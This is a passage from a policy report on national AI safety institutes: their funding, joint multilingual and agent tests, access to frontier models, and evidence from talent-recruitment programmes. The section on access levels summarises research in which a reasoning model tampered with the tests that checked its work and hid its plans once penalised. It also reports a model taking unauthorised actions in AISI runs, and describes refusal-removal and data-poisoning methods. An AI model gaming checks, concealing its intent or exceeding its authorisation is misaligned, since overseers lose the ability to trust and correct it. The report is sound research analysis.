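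The next difficulty is pay, because German rules generally stop federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues propose turning the institute into a company wholly owned by the government, like SPRIND, Germany's agency for high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself when it has compelling reasons to pay more, and also lets it carry 30% of its annual federal funding across financial years.

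The company form isn't enough, because parliament would also have to pass similar exemptions. Outside proposals for the budget start at €60 million to €75 million a year, about the same as AISI's budget. In July 2026 the German government said it could not yet give details of the permanent legal structure. Germany therefore has a coordinating team but does not yet have the means to hire the "world-class experts" its digital minister wants.

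### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in early 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but that figure isn't comparable with AISI's count of technical staff because it included lawyers, policy officials and people who promote AI adoption. In 2025 the office also invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks from general-purpose models.

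Unlike the national institutes, the AI Office can demand information from developers, and the Commission can penalise a company that refuses. The Office may therefore get more documents than AISI but less candour, because an engineer who would tell a scientific partner about an unexplained failure may want a lawyer present before telling a regulator.

### The institutes side by side

The table below compares these bodies. Public staff figures are poor, and a dash marks a figure with no confirmed public source. Budgets are in local currency except Singapore's, which is Weatherall's estimate in Australian dollars.

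| Body | Start | Budget | Technical staff | Where the people came from | Example of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50m over five years | — | Existing university groups and government researchers | Vector Institute's comparison of 11 models |
| Japan | February 2024 | — | — | Existing agency, with several ministries | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
| South Korea | November 2024 | — | — | State-funded research laboratory | Joint tests of AI agents |
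| Singapore | May 2024 | About A$11m a year | — | Existing university centre | Led joint tests in ten languages |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9m over four years | — | New recruits, plus partner organisations | Research on interacting agents |
| France | January 2025 | — | — | Four existing public bodies | Joint tests of AI agents |
| India | January 2025 | — | — | Universities and research bodies | Projects on detecting deepfakes |
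| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | — | — (over 125 staff in all roles) | Commission officials, new recruits and contractors | Contracts for model risk assessment |
| Germany | June 2026 | Not settled | — | Two existing agencies | Too new |

Value for money is hard to compare because staff figures are scarce. Canada's C$10 million a year might support more researchers than Australia's A$7.5 million, for instance. But university grants usually pay for only part of someone's time, so the 55 experts on Canadian projects are not equivalent to 55 full-time employees.

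### Joint tests

Small institutes have done some of their most concrete work together. Governments announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in May 2024, and it first met that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its tests have mostly addressed the basic problem that two competent teams can test the same model and get different results.

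In the first exercise, in late 2024, Britain, the United States and Singapore led tests of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and the model's tendency to invent things that weren't in a document it had been given. The teams wanted to see how small differences in method, such as the wording of a prompt, could change the scores.

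Singapore led the next exercise, on whether safeguards work outside English. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and ran them on two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Korean, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past the safeguards. People graded answers alongside an AI grader. The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and so did the AI grader's reliability. An institute that relied on an AI grader checked only in English could therefore misjudge a model's safety for most of its population.

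The third exercise, in 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while AISI led the cyber security tests. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Kenya and the European Commission also took part. The participants focused on how to test agents properly and warned against using the scores to judge the models. Australia contributed to all three subjects, according to its AI Safety Institute, and drew on Australian researchers outside the institute.

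These exercises offer smaller members a realistic way to contribute. Kenya doesn't need a large computing cluster to judge whether an answer in Kiswahili is dangerous, and a laboratory in San Francisco probably can't do it as well. The exercises also train new teams, because each team has to run the same procedure and explain any differences in its results. But the first two used open-weight models, so they provide little evidence of whether a developer would trust these institutes with an unreleased model.

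### Research priorities and bilateral agreements

In May 2025, after a conference of researchers from companies, universities and governments, Singapore published the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that American and Chinese scientists worked on together. The agenda divides AI safety research into three kinds of problem: measuring a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them after release through monitoring and intervention.

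The document's most useful idea is that rivals can share some safety research without giving up an advantage, as competing aircraft makers do with information about accidents. Better ways to measure a danger would help all developers, but it would be harder to share a method that also makes a model more capable. The document doesn't assign or fund this work, which would need programmes like Canada's grants and AISI's Alignment Project.

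In 2026 Britain made agreements with two of the newest institutes. The memorandum with Australia on 25 May commits AISI and its Australian counterpart to share information on frontier capabilities, testing methods and research findings, and allows for staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The agreement with Germany, set out in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, promises shared evaluation practice, aligned research priorities and exchanges of expertise, and requires cooperation to respect the EU AI Office's role. Australia and Canada had signed their own memorandum in March, published as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*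 (2026).

A secondment to AISI could be the fastest way for a new institute to train an evaluator. The visitor would learn how to plan a test, protect a confidential model and deal with a developer. The Inspect manual covers none of this. But neither British announcement gives a number of exchanges or a budget. Pralle and colleagues warn that, until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend heavily on what foreign partners choose to share. An agreement with AISI also won't remove any restrictions a developer places on what AISI can pass on.

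### What the 2026 ratings measure

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) in November 2026. The report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. It includes every country in the table and rates each on 22 indicators, from S at the top to D at the bottom. It does not combine the ratings into a national score, and it warns against reading them as a ranking.

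About two-thirds of the countries scored S or A for setting and updating standards. Nearly half did so for safety research, fewer than 40% for red-teaming and related tests, and about a fifth for controlling how AI is deployed. This order is plausible because joining a standards committee is easier than building a team that can break a model's safeguards.

The ratings are less useful for judging how good any institute is. To reach the top level for safety research, a country needs a national research body or programme, dedicated funding, a published method for assessing risk, and at least one official research report since 2024. The assessors answer yes or no to each, so a country with a weak programme, a small grant and a mediocre report would score the same as one with AISI's record. Missing evidence also counts as a no, which favours governments that publish a lot where researchers can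 find it.

France, Germany and Italy also get credit for EU laws, even though those laws don't give them any more evaluators. That is fair in a report on governance, but it would mislead someone using the report to compare research teams.

One criterion does come close to measuring quality. A country gets the top rating on benchmarks only if foreign institutions have used its tests or datasets to evaluate a model. More criteria like this would be useful, such as whether a developer fixed a fault that the country's institute found, or whether another team reproduced the institute's results. But Qiao and colleagues chose facts they could check in public records for all 24 countries, and few public records show whether developers fixed faults.

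### Which institutes can be judged?

Reuse of methods is the easiest of the four credibility tests to apply. Singapore does well because other institutes adopted the procedures it led in two joint exercises. Canada has some evidence too, from the Vector Institute's work on Inspect Evals, though Vector deserves more of the credit than the government's institute. Japan has published guides that others could use, but publishing them doesn't show that anyone has used them.

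It is much harder to tell whether developers act on these institutes' findings. Australia's institute has memorandums with frontier laboratories, and Anthropic signed one with Japan's in October 2025. These agreements might lead to serious testing, but there is no well-documented case of either institute finding a fault that a company then fixed before release. The EU AI Office could eventually provide the best evidence, since a company that ignores it risks a penalty.

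The participants in the multilingual exercise deserve some credit for publishing unwelcome results. They reported weaknesses in the safeguards they tested, and one of the two models came from Mistral, a French company, while France was taking part. It would be harder for an institute to criticise its own ministry's favourite AI project, or to publish a failure of its own, as AISI has done.

Few of these bodies can pass the timing test yet, because their known evaluations used models already on the market. Canada got money to researchers within seven months and Germany had a nucleus running within two months, but neither has published a pre-release evaluation. Australia's institute was announced just over a year ago, so it has until about the end of 2027 to meet the two-year standard for producing useful results.

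Singapore's is therefore the only national institute here that has published enough work to be judged reasonably, if only partially. Canada's grant programme can be judged as a funder, and LawZero will have to be judged on whether its design works. Participation in joint tests or a list of funded projects is not enough to show whether the teams in South Korea, France and India are capable or just well connected.

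## What can recruited researchers do without frontier models and large computing budgets?

AISI's early tests depend on the goodwill of developers, and the events of autumn 2026 showed that they also depend on the US government. Most other institutes have published tests only of models already on the market. A newly recruited team should therefore expect to do much of its research without unreleased models and with far less computing power than a developer has. These constraints hardly affect some kinds of research but make others impossible.

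### How AISI lost early access in autumn 2026

American officials tightened their control over new models over the summer. In June, the month of the export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 4 August the administration met technology leaders to finalise a pre-release security review for advanced models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review covers only closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. The White House did not publish the voluntary framework when it finalised it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains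 hidden*), so outsiders could not check what it meant for foreign testers.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, although Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

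The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

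This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software can find them in American government software too, and officials would want to fix those flaws first. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House was weighing the cyber risks of increasingly capable models after a series of incidents. But approved American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1, so the precaution did not keep the model inside government until the flaws were fixed.

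On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Butcher calls the original instruction an order, while Stan calls it a request. The difference mattered little to AISI, because Anthropic appears to have complied.

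The next day Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access", and that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Politico's report had been about OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It probably lasted longer for Anthropic's models, since 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal. The two companies launched four models in those 40 days.

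### Legal powers in Britain and the EU

No British law could have compelled the companies to share their models. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee of MPs warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when a company and the government disagree about whether a model is safe. It also notes that most leading models come from companies outside British jurisdiction.

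Ministers had already begun to seek such powers. In October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) explains that the clause would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. This is an indirect way to gain access to an unreleased model, which has no customers yet, although the law might already cover its developer because customers use an older model.

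Such a law would have given Anthropic a reason to resist the White House's request, or at least forced it to choose which government to refuse. But a company can avoid that choice by releasing its model later in Britain, or not at all. Smith, who opposes the clause, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulation, which is plausible for the EU, but Britain had no law on frontier AI at the time, so privacy rules or ordinary commercial decisions must explain at least some of the delays there.

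The EU has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it on their behalf, including to its source code. Researchers recruited by a European country could therefore test a model even if its developer would prefer not to give them access.

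However, the Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they are more useful for examining a model already on sale than for getting early access to one. They give the Commission little power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. A smaller country that copied the Act would also have less bargaining power, because a developer would lose little by leaving its market.

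### Four levels of access

Anyone with an account can question a released model through its public interface, and some developers also sell a service for training their models further. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it about subjects the examples didn't cover. On a set of selected questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Researchers at OpenAI later investigated the cause of what this small outside team had found.

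Outside researchers with this kind of access depend on the developer, which can change or withdraw the model halfway through a study and decides which services to sell. They also see only the model's answers, after any safeguards have acted on them.

Downloadable weights remove most of those problems. A researcher can keep a copy indefinitely, look inside it and alter it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 open-weight chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it read harmful requests and then harmless ones. The average difference between the two gave them a direction in the model's internal space. Removing that direction from the model's calculations largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Researchers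 could not run this experiment through a chat window, which gives no access to a model's internal activity. The result also matters for policy, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its refusals in the same way.

Testing a developer's internal version of a model can reveal behaviour that the public version hides. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In that test, AISI saw the model take unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs. With the safeguards on, AISI would have measured the model and safeguards together, and learned less about what an attacker could do after breaking the safeguards.

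Some questions can only be answered by training a model at or near full scale. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied a reasoning model during its training at OpenAI. The model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by tampering with the tests that checked its work. It often wrote down its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second model could catch it. But when the researchers also penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. This result gives developers good reason not to train against a model's visible reasoning, and it would have been hard to obtain without a developer's training system.

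Outsiders can train smaller models. AISI's study of corrupted training data used models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour at every model size tested. The result is useful because it contradicted the assumption that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed share of the data. Companies that sell much larger models would have to test whether it holds for those.

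### What can open-weight models stand in for?

The value of research on open-weight models depends partly on how far they trail the best closed models. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that, on AISI's trend, the length of cyber tasks that models can finish was doubling every five months. If progress follows that trend and open-weight models lag by *m* months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*m*/5) times as long. That is about 1.7 times as long for a four-month lag and 2.6 times for a seven-month lag. When the best closed model can finish a task that takes a person ten hours, the best open-weight model should therefore manage one of roughly four to six hours. The real difference may be larger, because the newest models had substantially exceeded the trend.

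A model half a year old is recent enough for a lot of research. A team can use one to learn most of what it wants to know about how refusals work, whether a monitor can catch a misbehaving agent, or how to score a test fairly. Such studies often take longer than half a year, so even a team that started with the newest model would publish after developers had replaced it.

Open-weight models are also the right models to study for some national security questions. Criminals can download them, remove the safeguards and run them without any company watching, so an institute that tests them is measuring a danger its country already faces. Early access to closed models adds advance warning. If a closed model can break into a type of network that older models could not, the lag between closed and open-weight models suggests that a government has perhaps four to seven months to strengthen those networks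 before anyone can download a model that does the same. A team with only open-weight models would learn of the threat only once such a model had been released.

Open-weight models are a poor substitute for closed ones in other respects. A test of one company's open-weight model can't reveal a fault in another company's closed model, show whether that company's safeguards work, or inform the decision to release the closed model. The four-to-seven-month gap applies to cyber tasks and may be wider or narrower for deception, persuasion or biology, so an institute should measure the gap in its own subject before relying on it.

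Open weights are politically more dependable than access granted by a developer. The American pre-release review doesn't cover them, and no government can recall a copy that a researcher has already downloaded. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also sees a danger in this, since nobody can easily control a harmful model after its release. Researchers still depend on companies, many of them Chinese, choosing to publish the weights of new models.

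### Irving's case for independent research

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, now thinks lack of access matters less than he once believed. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. He thought most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside a developer, where he would have deeper access and more computing power. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) calls that "a bad take".

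Irving argues that company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that it is unclear whether that range will be enough. In his account, company researchers concentrate on the experiments that only they can run, and then find it easy to believe that these experiments matter most. Cultural preferences and a degree of groupthink narrow the range further. Independent organisations could try the strategies that companies are not pursuing.

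AISI's research on restraining untrustworthy models, known as AI control, supports Irving. No developer had such defences in place when AISI began this work, so one group of its researchers simulated them while another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors that check what their agents do, though the monitors don't hold each action for approval. Irving doesn't claim that AISI brought this about, but the work was worth doing, and AISI could start it without a developer's permission.

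Irving concedes that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that requires reinforcement learning at full scale or full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. These are big exceptions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, which is how the model that Baker and colleagues studied learned to cheat. If the most dangerous behaviors also arise this way, and only in the largest models, outsiders can propose remedies but can't confirm that they work.

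An independent team can partly test a remedy for misalignment by running reinforcement learning on an open-weight model. It could show that the remedy fails, which would save a developer from trying it, but success would be weaker evidence because the remedy might still fail on a more capable model. So alignment researchers outside companies can develop ideas and run early experiments on their own, but they will often need a developer for the final test. Control research has less of this problem, since a good monitor should work even if nobody knows why the model misbehaves.

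The claim that companies work on a narrow range of strategies is also hard to check. Irving's impression is valuable because he has worked both inside and outside the companies, but he doesn't count projects or compare budgets. He also has a stake in the question, as he is leaving AISI to start an independent alignment organisation. He is cautious about its prospects, though. He plans a portfolio of approaches and writes that none of them is "all that likely to work".

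If he is right, governments should choose carefully whom they recruit and what work they assign. A researcher from a frontier company brings skills that are hard to find elsewhere, but may also bring the company's view of which problems matter, as Irving says he did. A team that repeats a developer's experiments on smaller machines will probably add little. A team would do better to choose approaches that frontier companies neglect, and to include some people who have never worked at such a company.

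### The cost of AI for the researchers

Even a team that studies only released models must pay to use them, and researchers now rely on AI for much of their work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At 230 working days a year, that is $552,000 per researcher, or about $55 million for 100 researchers. This is around four times the £10.5 million in salaries that AISI might pay 100 technical staff, and well over half of AISI's annual funding.

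The figure is a rough guide to what a public institute would spend. OpenAI runs its own models, so its real cost is presumably below the list price, and an institute might negotiate a discount or get free use of a model it is testing. But if a few of OpenAI's researchers use far more than the median, the average is above the median, and 100 researchers would cost more than $55 million. Training experiments would add to the bill.

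An institute could spend much less. The table below shows the annual cost of a small team and a large one at different fractions of OpenAI's daily use.

| AI use per researcher per day | Cost per researcher | 30 researchers | 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 (a tenth) | $55,200 | $1.7m | $5.5m |
| $1,200 (half) | $276,000 | $8.3m | $27.6m |
| $2,400 (the same) | $552,000 | $16.6m | $55.2m |

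Many middle powers can afford the lowest row, but their researchers would work more slowly. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers who can't afford to delegate such tasks to agents must do the work themselves, while developers release new models faster. Higher pay would do little for them if they lacked the budget to work at a competitive pace. A government planning to recruit researchers should probably set a budget for AI use alongside each salary, and expect to revise it every few months.

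Computing equipment can also arrive after the researchers who need it. Canada was quick to fund safety researchers, but its AI computing project has been delayed by one to two years. A delay that long would take up half or all of a 24-month contract like those AISI offers. Researchers can rent computing power from a cloud company in the meantime, but the largest providers are American, so a country that wants to depend less on the United States may not want to rent for long. It would be safer to order the equipment before hiring people who can't work without it, and to recruit first for projects that need only an ordinary account or a few rented processors.

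## Have national talent programmes attracted top researchers and raised output?

Governments were paying scientists to move country long before AI safety institutes existed, and economists have studied the results closely. The most useful case is China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which began recruiting in 2011 and offered money and full-time jobs to scientists under 40 working abroad.

Although China is one of the two leading AI nations, in 2011 it was trying to do what middle powers want to do now, which is to catch up in research by hiring people with experience gained elsewhere. The programme was large and is unusually easy to study. In *Bootstrapping Science?*, Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022) used archived government web pages to recover the names of the scientists it selected up to 2017, and found that almost everyone who joined moved to China to work full time. The senior branch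 of the same plan kept its list secret and often let recruits keep their American posts, which later made US prosecutors suspicious (Axios, *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*, 2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much work China got from the senior recruits.

### Who came and who declined

The young recruits received a bonus of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and could apply for a research grant of one to three million yuan. Their universities added money and places for doctoral students. A Chinese university had to nominate each candidate. Experts then reviewed applications and interviewed candidates, and a central office made the final choice.

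Ash and colleagues counted 16,190 applicants, of whom the government selected 3,589 (22%). Using websites and CVs, they found that 3,083 of those selected (86%) took up the post. The share who moved to China may be slightly higher, because Ash and colleagues counted anyone working somewhere other than their officially listed institution as having declined, even if the new employer was also Chinese.

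The average Young Thousand Talents recruit was 34.6 years old and had finished a doctorate five and a half years earlier. Most worked in laboratory sciences and engineering, and only about 5% of their papers were in computer science. The programme was open to all nationalities, but few non-Chinese researchers used it, according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. It mostly brought Chinese researchers home, and China had a very large number of them abroad. A country with only a few dozen of its own AI safety researchers abroad would have to recruit mostly foreigners, who may be less willing to come.

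In a 2023 article in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared scientists who accepted offers from the first four cohorts of China's Young Thousand Talents programme with scientists who declined. Before the offer, the decliners published an average of 2.93 papers a year and the returnees 2.39, according to *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford. The gap in jobs was much wider, with 89% of the decliners holding a faculty post abroad, compared with 14% of the returnees. The decliners also had about seven times as much grant money.

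Summaries of the article differ on how many returnees it covered. SCCEI gives 399, along with 73 decliners. But Axios, Physics World and Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists* (2023) all give 339, and Times Higher Education interviewed Wang, so 339 is almost certainly right.

Shi's team concluded that the programme attracted very good young scientists but not the best. They ranked the returnees in the top 15% of early-career scientists in the US with Chinese surnames, and the decliners in the top 10%. The gap is small, and with only 73 decliners, a few prolific people could account for much of it. The difference in jobs is more informative. Wang told Times Higher Education that the offer appealed much less to researchers who could already fund their own work abroad than to capable researchers who lacked funding. Freedom from administrators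 also mattered to top researchers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*.

The study may even understate how many top scientists stayed away, because it covers only people who received an offer and misses those who never let a Chinese university nominate them.

The balance has shifted since those first cohorts. Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou (2026), discussed in SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, tracked scientists who published in the most selective chemistry, physics, life-science and general science journals and whose affiliation moved from abroad to China. The number of these returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Among ethnically Chinese scientists in the US, the more-cited half's likelihood of returning rose by about three percentage points relative to the less-cited half's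 between 2003 and 2022, with nearly all of that change in chemistry. More than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for China in 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026).

These figures cover everyone who went back, whether or not a programme paid them. By 2022 Chinese science was also much stronger than it had been in 2011, and the US was a less comfortable place for many Chinese scientists. A programme that started today in a country with little AI safety research would probably do about as well as China's did with its early cohorts, and attract researchers who don't yet have their own teams.

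### How researchers measure the effect

Young scientists tend to publish more as their careers advance, wherever they work. A programme that picks promising people will therefore look successful even if it does nothing for them. Researchers usually combine matching with difference-in-differences to account for this.

Matching compares each recruit with a scientist who did not join the programme but was similar beforehand. Ash and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability of joining from their field, career length, university ranking and several years of papers and citations, then paired each recruit with the non-recruit whose estimated probability was closest. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*, instead combined several similar scientists into a composite whose past output tracked the recruit's year by year.

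Difference-in-differences then compares how much each side changed. Suppose a recruit published two papers a year before moving and four afterwards, while the matched scientist went from two to three. The recruit gained two papers and the match gained one, so the estimated effect is:

(4 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 1 paper a year

The calculation assumes that without the programme, the recruit's output would have changed by as much as the match's. This is more believable if their outputs had followed similar trends for years beforehand, but no one can prove it. A scientist might return home because a laboratory abroad is closing, or to pursue an idea that needs a big team. Either reason could also affect output, and neither would show up in a list of publications.

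### Recruits' own output

The main studies of the programme reach quite different results, partly because they compare recruits with different people.

| Study | Comparison group | Recruits' output relative to that group |
|---|---|---|
| Shi, Liu and Wang, in SCCEI | Similar scientists who stayed in academia abroad | 27% more papers |
| Huang and colleagues | Similar scientists who moved to China without the award | 0.9 more papers a year, 18% more citations |
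| Huang and colleagues | Similar scientists who never moved country | 2.1 more papers a year, 34% more citations |
| Ash and colleagues | Similar scientists with Chinese surnames and experience abroad | No net change over six years |

Shi's team found that the biggest change was in who led the research. Returnees had 2.4 times as many last-authored papers as their peers abroad, and in most sciences the last author is the head of the laboratory. The ratio fell to 1.4 after controlling for funding and team size. With the same controls, returnees "barely outperformed" their peers on total papers, according to the study as quoted by Times Higher Education.

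The gain was still real, because the programme offered money and students as well as the move. But it came mostly from giving capable people a laboratory, rather than from other aspects of the move. None of these studies tests whether giving the same money to young scientists already in China would have achieved as much.

Huang and colleagues come closest, because both groups in their first comparison moved to China and only one had the award. But they found a good match on publications for only 555 of the 1,563 recruits they studied. They think the rest were too strong to match with other returnees, so the figure of 0.9 papers may not hold for the best recruits. Marini and Yang (2021), in *The research productivity of Chinese academic returnees from the Global West*, also found that recruits' paper counts rose compared with those of similar Chinese researchers at American universities.

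Ash and colleagues report the least encouraging results. Recruits published less than the researchers they were matched with for about three years after the move. They published 13.5% more in years four to six, but this only made up for the earlier loss. The work of moving, hiring a team and finding money most likely caused the dip. Recruits started to write more papers with colleagues at their new institution only after three years.

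The findings differ partly because the studies covered different people. Shi's returnees had studied abroad, whereas 39% of the recruits in Ash's data had Chinese doctorates, and Ash and colleagues found that the programme helped recruits with foreign doctorates more. Ash's comparison group also wasn't limited to scientists who stayed abroad, so some may have returned to China with other funding, which would make the award look less valuable.

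The studies do agree on timing. Huang and colleagues found little difference in output in the first years and a widening gap after that. By the sixth year, the gap between recruits and returnees who had no award was about three papers a year. Axios reports that Shi's team followed returnees for seven years. The programme would have looked like a failure after two years.

Both studies also found that the gains depend on the field. Shi's team found large effects in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, but not in mathematics or theoretical physics, where researchers need less equipment and fewer assistants. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with computer science among the fields that gained more.

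The results for the life sciences are less clear. In Shi's study, returning life scientists published more papers than their peers abroad, but Ru's team found that they fell behind similar scientists who stayed in the US. Returning chemists did better than similar chemists who stayed, and physicists had mixed results. Ru's team measured citations in elite journals rather than numbers of papers, and included returnees from outside the programme. Both findings could be true if life scientists returned to bigger laboratories and produced more papers that fewer people cited.

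### Did colleagues benefit?

A government might accept a modest return from the recruits' own work if they also improved their colleagues' work. Economists call this effect on colleagues a peer spillover, and it could be positive or negative. A newcomer can bring ideas and contacts, but can also take money, students and promotions that would otherwise have gone to colleagues.

The same team has reported opposite effects of Young Thousand Talents recruits on their colleagues' output. In *Bootstrapping Science?*, Draca, Ash and colleagues (December 2021) reported that researchers produced about 2% less after a recruit arrived, with the largest drop among those of similar seniority to the recruit. Their 2022 draft, seven months later, reported that colleagues each produced about 0.1 more papers a year, an increase of 1.9%, with no significant gain in citations. The team's estimate for the recruits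 themselves also changed, from a "large boost" to no net gain.

These differences matter because a small effect on each colleague adds up. The median department in the 2022 draft had 188 researchers, so a gain of 0.1 paper each comes to about 19 papers a year, counting a joint paper once for each author. The average recruit had published only about four a year before moving. A 2% loss would instead mean around 13 fewer papers a year for the department. Whether the programme looks worthwhile therefore depends on an estimate that changed sign between drafts.

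The estimate depends heavily on what the researchers assume would have happened without the recruits. In the simplest version of the 2022 calculation, colleagues gained 0.22 papers a year. When the team allowed each institution and field to have its own trend, that gain fell by more than half. The universities that won recruits were presumably improving already, so it is hard to tell how much of their later growth came from the recruits. The usual margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, because it is calculated on the assumption that the method is right.

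The positive estimate has lasted longer than the negative one. In their April 2024 slides for *Bootstrapping Science?*, Ash, Cai and colleagues still put it at about 0.1 paper a year, and it had held up in most of a dozen checks. They also found that the effect was larger where several recruits joined one department and close to zero where the recruit had a Chinese doctorate, which fits the idea that recruits pass on knowledge their colleagues lack. But they concluded that the programme did not change the overall trend in Chinese science. Departments with recruits attracted more good researchers and grew, but this mostly moved talent around the country.

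Ru's team reached a much more positive conclusion. They studied local scientists who already had co-authors outside China, to separate the effect of working with a returnee from that of having an international partner. The citation-based quality of these scientists' work rose about 8% in the year of their first paper with a returnee, and was about 15% higher three years later. For local scientists who had never worked with a returnee, SCCEI reports that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% gain.

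The result for collaborators is plausible, though returnees probably choose partners who are already improving. The 17% is harder to attribute to the returnee. Ru's team accounted for each institution's existing strength, but a university that is buying equipment and hiring well will both attract returnees and improve its other scientists' work. On this evidence, a government can reasonably hope that recruits will help their direct collaborators, but it shouldn't count on much benefit for anyone else.

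### Canada, Italy and Spain

Three middle powers have tried different ways of attracting researchers. Canada funded a few leading researchers, Italy cut taxes for anyone who qualified, and Spain offered contracts to promising scientists early in their careers.

The Canada Excellence Research Chairs, launched in 2008, give a university C$10 million over seven years, which it must match, to recruit a world-class researcher and build a team. *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program* (2020), by the evaluation division of two federal funding councils, SSHRC and NSERC, covers the first 26 chairholders. It compares publication records before and after each award, and compares them with those of other institutions and of holders of ordinary Canadian research chairs. It also uses interviews, case studies and a survey.

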